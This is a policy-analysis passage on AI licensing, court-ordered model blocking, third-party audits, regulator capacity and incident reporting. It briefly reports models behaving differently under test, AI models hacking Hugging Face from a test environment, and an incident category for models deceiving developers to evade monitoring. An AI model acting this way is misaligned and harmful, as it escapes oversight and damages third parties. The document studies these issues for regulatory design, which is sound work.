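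Within one country, a licence to develop AI can be enforceable for the most advanced models while smaller ones escape it. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips for months and leave records with data-centre operators. Koonin argues that inspectors could not tell an AI training run on rented computers from a weather forecast. That is too pessimistic about the largest runs, but more convincing for Koonin's own example, a model with 70 billion parameters.

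No national licence can stop a foreign developer from training a model abroad. A deployment licence reaches further, because a government can forbid foreign companies to sell unapproved models to its residents, but it would not stop residents from downloading a foreign model whose parameters are public. Koonin concludes that domestic oversight can hold a country's own companies to account but cannot limit what the rest of the world develops. Licensing is therefore better suited to preventing a domestic company from releasing a uniquely dangerous model than to keeping an ability out of circulation once several countries have it.

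### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Guha and colleagues worry that licensing would concentrate the AI industry, because large companies can afford the process more easily than small ones. They cite several other licensed fields:

- One study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, based on 63 of the 355 products that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018.
- Another found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers.
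- A 2015 White House report found that occupational licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations and lowers the wages of comparable unlicensed workers relative to licensed ones.
- Licensing in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of African Americans in those fields.

The drug figure overstates the effect of approval because it includes research and development, some of which a company would have needed anyway. Licensing improved the quality of service in some health occupations that had been unregulated, but there is some evidence of diminishing returns as requirements get stricter. That favours a few basic conditions for an AI licence over a long list.

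Licensing is also open to regulatory capture, which Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking. Research on American health care links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state requires a licence. The link doesn't prove that lobbying caused the laws, because physicians may spend more where legislators already agree with them.

In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing development.

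Supporters of licensing can reply that a narrow rule would spare most small companies and that public money could pay for the reviews. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power" when discussing blocking powers, and calls on governments and industry to ensure that independent evaluators have enough funding.

The reply is partly right. Suppose each review carries a $10 million fee. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, the fee would more than double the $7 million computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, but add only 14 per cent to the $70 million cost of a 10^26 run. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt the smaller developer, and public funding would remove the fee for the larger one.

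Neither measure pays for the delay. A start-up that spends $5 million a month on staff would spend another $50 million during a ten-month review, five times the cost of the review. Extra reviewers and a firm deadline would help it more than free reviews would. However, the rules must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the model gets its licence automatically, an understaffed agency will approve models it has not examined.

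Public funding makes reviewers less dependent on the companies they assess, but they still rely on those companies for technical knowledge. A narrow licensing rule will inevitably miss some efficient but dangerous models, so a drafter who narrows the licence to protect competition should keep lighter duties for the models left out.

### The dispute over stopping a dangerous model

A leading company can also use its influence to weaken a rule, as critics accused Anthropic of doing in October 2026. The draft bill that Politico published would let developers release models without a licence but allow the Commerce Department to stop dangerous ones. The dispute was mainly about how hard it would be for the department to use that power.

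| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | A federal court, at the department's request |
| What officials must show | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control |

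CFO Dive describes the FRONTIER Act's power, and Stanciuc describes the conditions in Anthropic's draft. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

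Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Cimino compared the proposal to the emergency orders that courts can issue over dangerous workplaces, and said the standard should not be so strict that officials never use the power. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects the comparison, because a workplace accident is an ordinary danger while some AI accidents might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz would let officials stop a model first and then let the developer quickly challenge the decision in court.

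The requirement that a risk be imminent matters most when a disaster is unlikely but enormous. Ignoring the other effects of an order, blocking a model is worthwhile when

probability of disaster × harm prevented > cost of blocking.

Suppose a temporary block costs $100 million and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. The block is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. A court that required officials to show that disaster was more likely than not would refuse the block whenever the chance was 50 per cent or less. On these figures, the critics are right that a demanding standard of proof would leave too many dangerous models available.

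The draft would make it harder for states to stop a model. Hashim reports that it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to make clearer that states keep a role in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model. The draft's effect on the federal government is less certain. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any agency other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. But that department also runs export controls, and Cimino said that the bill would leave those controls in place. If so, officials could still act as they did against Fable 5, and the court procedure would give them an additional power.

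The June episode supports both sides. Officials acted within days of the release, which a court case might not have allowed, but they gave Anthropic no detailed reasons that it could contest. A statute could keep the speed and reduce the risk of abuse by letting the department suspend a model for a short, fixed period. The department would have to give the developer its evidence at once, and the suspension would end unless a court extended it.

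## Auditing by outside parties

An agency that licenses a model, or a court that decides whether to halt one, relies mainly on evidence from the developer. An outside audit provides another source of evidence and can test the safety claims that developers publish, which disclosure laws mostly leave unverified. Guha and colleagues favour outside audits partly because the government could use them without greatly expanding its own technical staff. But an audit based on a poor standard is of little use, and an auditor who depends on the company has a reason to overlook problems.

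### Types of audit and the order of work

In a first-party audit, one team in a company checks a system that another team built. Banks use such teams to test their financial models. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as when a hospital tests diagnostic software before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor should be independent of the company. Guha and colleagues borrow a definition from financial accounting, under which an independent auditor receives nothing from the company except the audit fee. A public inspector meets a stricter test, because the company pays no fee.

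The order of work is much the same for each type. If a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons, an audit might proceed as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the scope, including which version of the model to test and which tools to connect to it.
2. They settle the standard, for example that no more than one in 1,000 attempts to bypass the safeguards may succeed.
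3. The developer gives the auditor access to the model, its records and the people who built the safeguards.
4. The auditor runs tests and checks the developer's own results.
5. The auditor reports the findings to the developer, a regulator or the public.
6. The developer fixes any problems, and the auditor tests the model again.

A company can weaken an audit by controlling what it covers and who sees the results. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. Guha and colleagues report that the company appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and that it showed the report only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, framed the questions its auditors asked. An auditor can answer a narrow question correctly and still leave customers with a false impression of the product.

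Another weakness of testing is that models may behave differently during it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists knowledge of such failures among the skills evaluators need.

### Why standards are the bottleneck

Financial auditors work with two sets of standards. Reporting standards govern how a company presents its accounts, for example when it counts a sale as revenue. Auditing standards govern how the auditor checks those accounts. AI auditors have few agreed standards of either kind.

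Two auditors can disagree about whether hiring software meets a requirement that it "does not discriminate" if they use different measures. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 from one group and 30 from the other would do the work well. Software that made no mistakes would select those 80 people. An auditor who looked at error rates would find nothing wrong, while an auditor who compared selection rates would find that the second group's rate was 0.6 times the first's, which fails the 80 per cent guideline. A law can end the dispute by naming one measure, but auditors may then miss forms of bias that the measure doesn't capture.

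Technical committees usually set standards slowly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the FBI began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967. A first standard followed in 1986 and another in 1993, and American airports and visa offices did not all collect ten fingerprints until 2008. Two international bodies, the ISO and the IEC, have worked jointly on AI standards since 2017. They define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment", but an auditor cannot tell from this definition which differences are unfair. Keeping one engineer on standards committees can cost a company more than $300,000 a year, which gives large companies an advantage in shaping the standards.

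Precise rules seem to improve audits. Guha and colleagues cite research on Belgian financial audits, where a rules-based approach reduced errors and made auditors more independent. One likely reason is that auditors can more easily refuse a client's request when they can point to a rule.

Inspectors need training to apply even a written standard consistently. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by Daniel Ho of the Stanford group, reports a randomised trial with food-safety inspectors in Seattle and King County. For more than four months, half the staff visited restaurants and other businesses in pairs, scored them separately and then discussed their differences. Both inspectors saw the same conditions, but they disagreed 60 per cent of the time on whether to cite a major violation. Guha and colleagues add that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

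Inconsistent auditors are a bigger problem when the company can choose among them. Suppose each auditor has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing a particular system. A company that sounds out three auditors has a

1 − 0.7^3 = 0.66

chance of finding at least one who would pass it, more than double the chance with an auditor assigned at random.

As of December 2026, AI standards were still incomplete. The EU AI Act relies on two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn its requirements for high-risk systems into technical standards. The White House has set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on AI companies' internal controls, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

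Without common standards, an evaluator may have to judge a developer by the developer's own rules. METR did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR had seen the private version of the risk report and much other confidential data, so lack of access does not fully explain the disagreement.

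Cybersecurity auditors often check a company against its own rules. In a SOC 2 audit, for example, they verify that a company has set up internal controls and follows them. This approach adapts well to new technology, but it can reward a company for following weak controls. For AI, a legislature could require this kind of audit now and add fixed tests for a few specific dangers as experts agree on them.

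### The Gujarat trial

The most direct evidence on auditor independence comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Among plants that disclosed the price, the average was about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

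*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
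| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 per cent of them on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When the researchers had the measurements repeated, 59 per cent of readings were above the limit. About 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. This resembles the way firms bunch below regulatory thresholds, but here the auditors created the cluster by inventing figures.

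The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average emissions from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave those plants the most reason to respond. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. More honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

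The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped once auditors were paid for accuracy, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

A legislature that wanted to copy the system for AI would need a permanent source of money. Guha and colleagues describe the auditors' pay as government funding, but the researchers who ran the study had raised the money for it. A levy on developers could fund the AI audits instead. If 20 developers each paid $6 million a year, the levy could cover a $5 million audit of each and leave $20 million for repeat tests. An agency would assign the auditors, so no developer could reward a lenient auditor with more work.

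Tests are harder to repeat for AI than for air and water. A second team would need the same model version, tools and settings, so developers would have to preserve them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and expertise important alongside access.

### New York City's Local Law 144

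New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor must not have developed or used the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city twice delayed enforcement after receiving many comments and questions about what the audits had to contain.

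The law sets no minimum score, so an employer can keep using a tool that scores poorly. The law relies mainly on publicity, the threat of lawsuits under other laws, and applicants' freedom to look elsewhere.

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement.

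Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score a weight of 40 per cent and the interview and work history 30 per cent each, so the law applies. The second gives the score 33 per cent, the interview 34 per cent and work history 33 per cent, so the law does not apply unless the employer uses the score to overrule the other factors. The software has a similar influence on applicants in both cases, but only the first employer's applicants get the protection of an audit. An employer can also change the weights on paper without changing how managers decide.

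For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had published an audit.

An employer without a published audit may have broken the law. It may also have no covered software, have decided that its managers make the decisions rather than the software, or have posted its audit on a page the students could not find. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". 14 audits would mean a compliance rate of 70 per cent if 20 of the 267 employers used covered tools, but only 7 per cent if 200 did.

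Employers' survey answers show how much the law's reach depends on the definition. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company that used such tools elsewhere said it had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That may protect New York applicants from biased software, but not applicants in other cities.

**Unpublished audits.** The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 selection ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

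Selective publication could reconcile these findings. Suppose 50 of 100 audited tools score above 0.8. If employers publish 45 of those audits and two of the other 50, 96 per cent of the published audits will show a score above 0.8. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, which can help applicants sue. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If publishing an audit creates a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $10 million, the expected cost is $1 million, so hiding the audit for a year is cheaper even if the employer is certain to be fined.

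Auditors have a better reason for leaving out some results, since ratios for very small groups could mislead readers. They may omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and this removed about a fifth of the ratios in the published reports. Suppose software selects 40 per cent of the largest group, and each of 15 applicants from a small group also has a 40 per cent chance of selection. The software could easily select anywhere from four to eight of the 15 by chance, which gives a ratio between 0.67 and 1.33. The city lets employers pool their data if they use the same vendor's tool, which can make small groups large enough to assess. But pooled figures may hide problems at a single employer.

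In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible for the law had examined audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, their review showed how much the original inspectors had missed. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

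In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that a hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer. In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells help with bias audits, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

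The department's reply offers little reassurance. If applicants do not know that software scored them, and misdirected calls never reach the department, officials will see few complaints even if violations are common. A better law would require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether software scores its applicants and how managers use the scores. Omitting the statement would itself be a violation, and officials would have a list of employers to check.

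The law also makes employers responsible for the audit, though most lease their software from vendors that hold the code and training data. Some critics would make the vendors responsible. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, but a national law could require vendors to audit their tools and employers to check their own use of the results.

### The evaluator arrangements of late 2026

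The most advanced AI developers have begun giving outsiders much deeper access than New York's auditors usually get. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to its own employees'. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). Reuters reports that six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December.

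All these arrangements let the developer choose who examines it, as plants chose their auditors under Gujarat's existing system. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. When Amodei proposed the arrangement, he compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. A developer that disliked METR's findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

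METR may face less financial pressure than a commercial auditor. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That could let it stop working with any one developer, provided that the developers it assesses are not important funders. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting company. Research on financial audits suggests that auditors are more accurate when they cannot sell other services to the same client, so a ban on such sales would matter more for a consulting company than for a non-profit.

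Personal relationships can also affect independence. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for accountants might disqualify METR. The concern is fair, but few people outside the industry have the skills to do this work. METR did not always present its work as auditing, and said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

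Anthropic has given six METR staff company equipment and office space. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Such access can reveal how a developer trains and uses models internally, which a test of the finished product would miss. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, so what they can discover depends on how broad it is.

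Independent researchers without an invitation from the developer have much less access. Companies can use terms of service to restrict testing of their public products. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", a legal protection that would let uninvited researchers test public models but would not give them access to internal records.

**Freedom to publish.** Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers.

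That is a legitimate reason, since publishing a better training method could increase the danger being assessed. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. METR reduced this problem by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which is better evidence of independence than a contract. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

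A legislature could resolve much of this conflict by giving a regulator access to the full report. The public would see the edited version, and the regulator could check whether the developer had removed anything merely because it was embarrassing.

Under the Accord, companies pledge to hire auditors by 31 December, but they are free to choose which ones. The deadline falls a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so auditors who start in January will have to choose their own criteria or apply the company's. They could still use the first weeks to find out which records exist. Progress will depend on whether the standards are specific enough for two auditors to reach the same conclusion, and on whether auditors can publish the finding when a company fails.

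### An oversight board for AI auditors

American accounting once had similar problems. Accountants took decades to develop professional standards, and self-regulation did not prevent the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Congress responded the next year with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes auditing standards, registers the firms that audit public companies and inspects samples of their work.

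Guha and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, under which private auditors would do most of the auditing. The board could require auditors to have suitable training, limit the other services they sell to clients and remove firms that repeatedly miss serious problems. It could also manage a central pool for auditors' fees and arrange repeat tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would go further than the PCAOB model, under which public companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

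Studies have linked PCAOB inspections to better audits in the United States and abroad. Yet in 2022 the board expected to find deficiencies in about 40 per cent of the audits it inspected. Some critics take this as evidence that the board is too lenient and want harsher penalties. Accounting firms complain that it punishes technical errors that have little effect on quality. The figure alone can't settle the dispute, because stricter inspectors also find more deficiencies.

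The cost of an AI board would depend heavily on its scope. In 2022 the PCAOB inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed over 800 audits. If an AI board covered only the roughly 30 models that Epoch AI expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and reviewed one audit in five, it would do six reviews. If it also covered 10,000 employers with hiring software, the same sampling rate would add 2,000 reviews a year. A legislature would do better to start with the most advanced developers.

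Audits are also expensive. A $5 million annual audit would cost 1 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 17 per cent for one earning $30 million. Guha and colleagues warn that audits could be expensive for online platforms too, because they may run dozens of algorithms at once and adjust them constantly. As with licences, the board could require a new audit only after major changes and let auditors sample the rest.

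Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. Pymetrics had already built its own tool for testing hiring software when it worked with a political strategy firm to lobby for New York's audit law. A company that already has an audit method has an advantage when the law requires audits, especially if its method becomes the standard. Audit firms also benefit from broad requirements, whether or not the audits reduce harm.

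A board could limit this influence by publishing its inspection results and excluding people with a financial interest in the companies it covers. It could also require people to wait a year before moving between a developer and the team that audits it. But these restrictions shrink an already small pool of qualified people, so the board would have to train new auditors as well as regulate existing ones.

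## Enforcement, agency capacity and incident reporting

Auditors can report that a developer has broken a rule, but they cannot fine the developer or take its model off the market. A legislature has to give those powers to existing agencies or to a new one for AI.

### One AI agency or many

Guha and colleagues advise against a single AI "superregulator" because at least eight American agencies already regulate some use of AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, the Department of Transportation oversees self-driving cars and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines hiring software. The other five cover housing, consumer finance, product safety, advertising and securities. A new agency would have to absorb these powers or coordinate with all eight, and its staff would know less about medicine or lending than the existing regulators do.

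Guha and colleagues also find little evidence that such reorganisations work. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who compared presidents' enthusiasm for reorganisations to fad diets. They also worry that a new agency would draw scarce AI specialists away from existing ones. One Justice Department programme on civil rights and AI listed a single attorney and had requested 24 full-time staff. Companies compete for the same people. By November 2026, one contributor to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and another to OpenAI. A third, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the Stanford article, had moved to Anthropic.

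The argument for a central agency is that separate agencies might not notice that errors in medicine, hiring and lending came from the same general-purpose model, and none of them would be responsible for the model itself. A model that escapes from a test or helps someone make a pathogen also doesn't clearly fall within any of the eight agencies' fields.

The shortage of specialists is also a reason for some centralisation. If a government divides 40 specialists equally among eight agencies, each agency gets five, whereas a central team could assign 20 to one urgent case. Guha and colleagues suggest an office of AI experts in the executive branch, inspired by the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 750 reports for Congress over 23 years. They acknowledge that agencies might ignore such an office if consulting it were optional and resent the delay if consulting it were compulsory.

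Their objections apply more strongly to an agency that would take over every use of AI than to one that supervises only general-purpose models and leaves hospitals and lenders to existing regulators. The EU divides the work in roughly this way, but member states are behind schedule on their part. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the European Commission which office would act as their contact point, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

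### Staff and powers in 2026

| Body | Main powers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines | 36 staff in its evaluation unit |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | The office receives incident reports; the Attorney General can sue for penalties | The Attorney General is hiring AI experts |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | A new office can write detailed rules | The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
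| US federal testing body (CAISSI) | Tests models that companies submit voluntarily | Very small, with no permanent head |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But Stan puts the number of evaluators at 36, roughly one for every two models above 10^25 FLOP if the earlier estimate of 54 to 86 such models is right. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

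California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's office will have an advantage over California's because it can write detailed rules.

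The federal testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the weakest of the four. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

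CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a model had to do to pass. A bill that a House committee approved in June would write the federal AI security center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

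### When concealment pays

A developer that cares only about money will hide a violation when

compliance cost > chance of detection × (penalty + other losses if caught).

The table assumes that compliance costs $20 million and that a developer caught hiding a single violation pays the maximum penalty and loses nothing else. It treats a euro as worth a dollar.

| Law and developer | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection above which concealment stops paying |
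|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | None; concealment always pays |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | None; concealment always pays |
| EU AI Act, $10 billion revenue | $300 million | 6.7 per cent |
| EU AI Act, $800 million revenue | $24 million | 83 per cent |
| EU AI Act, $30 million revenue | $15 million | None; concealment always pays |

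The EU figures are based on the maximum fine for general-purpose models, which is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American penalties deter more than they appear to, because complying with the current duties probably costs much less than $20 million. If compliance with SB 53 costs $0.5 million, a fine of $1 million deters concealment once the chance of detection passes 50 per cent. Prosecutors may also find several violations in one case. But if legislators add costly duties, such as frequent outside evaluations, without raising the fines, concealment will become more attractive.

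Other losses can matter more than the fine. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, a developer will spend $20 million on compliance only if it expects to lose more than $100 million when caught. The fine under SB 53 accounts for $1 million of that. The other $99 million would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits and similar costs, and equals about 1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer earning $10 billion but 12 per cent for one earning $800 million. In the EU, an order restricting a model could also be very expensive. A developer that earns $2 billion a year in Europe would lose about $170 million if that revenue stopped for a month.

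Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). At that rate, 10,000 violations could bring up to $100 million in penalties, before damages. Lawsuits usually need an identifiable victim, however, so they deter false compute figures less than they deter products that injure people.

Whistleblowers increase the chance of detection. If ten employees know about a violation and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

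1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40.

If only three of them have legal protection and the others stay silent, the chance falls to 14 per cent, and the losses needed to deter concealment rise from $50 million to $140 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its protection in this way. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices a false report may have to rely on more general laws.

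### The first enforcement cases

Most of the early American cases have used general laws instead of new AI laws. On 16 January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta ordered xAI to stop the creation of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Florida's suit relies on consumer protection law, negligence and other older legal grounds.

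In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaching its own safety plan when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the plan's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", which leaves it unclear whether the office opened an investigation.

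The complaint shows how hard it is to enforce a promise the developer wrote. A similar dispute arose in July over the models that hacked Hugging Face. Critics said the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI did not respond to specific questions about this from Fortune (2026). A legislature could reduce such disputes by requiring developers to publish the risk level they assign to each model and the evidence for it.

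The hack also led several states to investigate. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter from a group of attorneys general faulting the company for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Bonta opened an investigation. These cases support Guha and colleagues' view that existing authorities can act without a new agency. But each state needs the same technical evidence, so a shared team of experts would save them work.

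The European AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

### What an incident report should cover

Incident reporting is Guha and colleagues' first recommendation, partly because a government can start collecting reports without much technical expertise. The government can also borrow from existing reporting systems for medical products, aviation and cybersecurity. A legislature has to decide which incidents count, who reports them, how quickly, and who analyses the reports.

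California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

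Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face hack arguably met the first two conditions of the fourth category, but that the catastrophic risk condition would be the hardest to satisfy. Pho reported in Mission Local that California found the hack fell below its reporting threshold, and the catastrophic risk condition may help explain why. The definition is circular in practice, because officials often need a report before they can judge whether an incident shows a higher risk.

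| Decision | SB 53 | A broader rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Serious harm, or deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Also model theft, loss of control and unexpected dangerous abilities, even if nobody is hurt |
| Who reports | Developers must; the public may | Also businesses that use the model |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A short notice within days and a full report later |
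| Who analyses | The state's emergency office | A technical team that can demand more details and share its findings |

The broader rule draws partly on Arnold and Llerena's proposals. Its main advantage is that it would cover near misses. OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report at that point could have prompted officials to ask whether the company's test environment was secure.

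Reporting shouldn't depend on the developer alone. KQED notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model may see an error that the model's developer never learns about. A register would show officials which model was involved.

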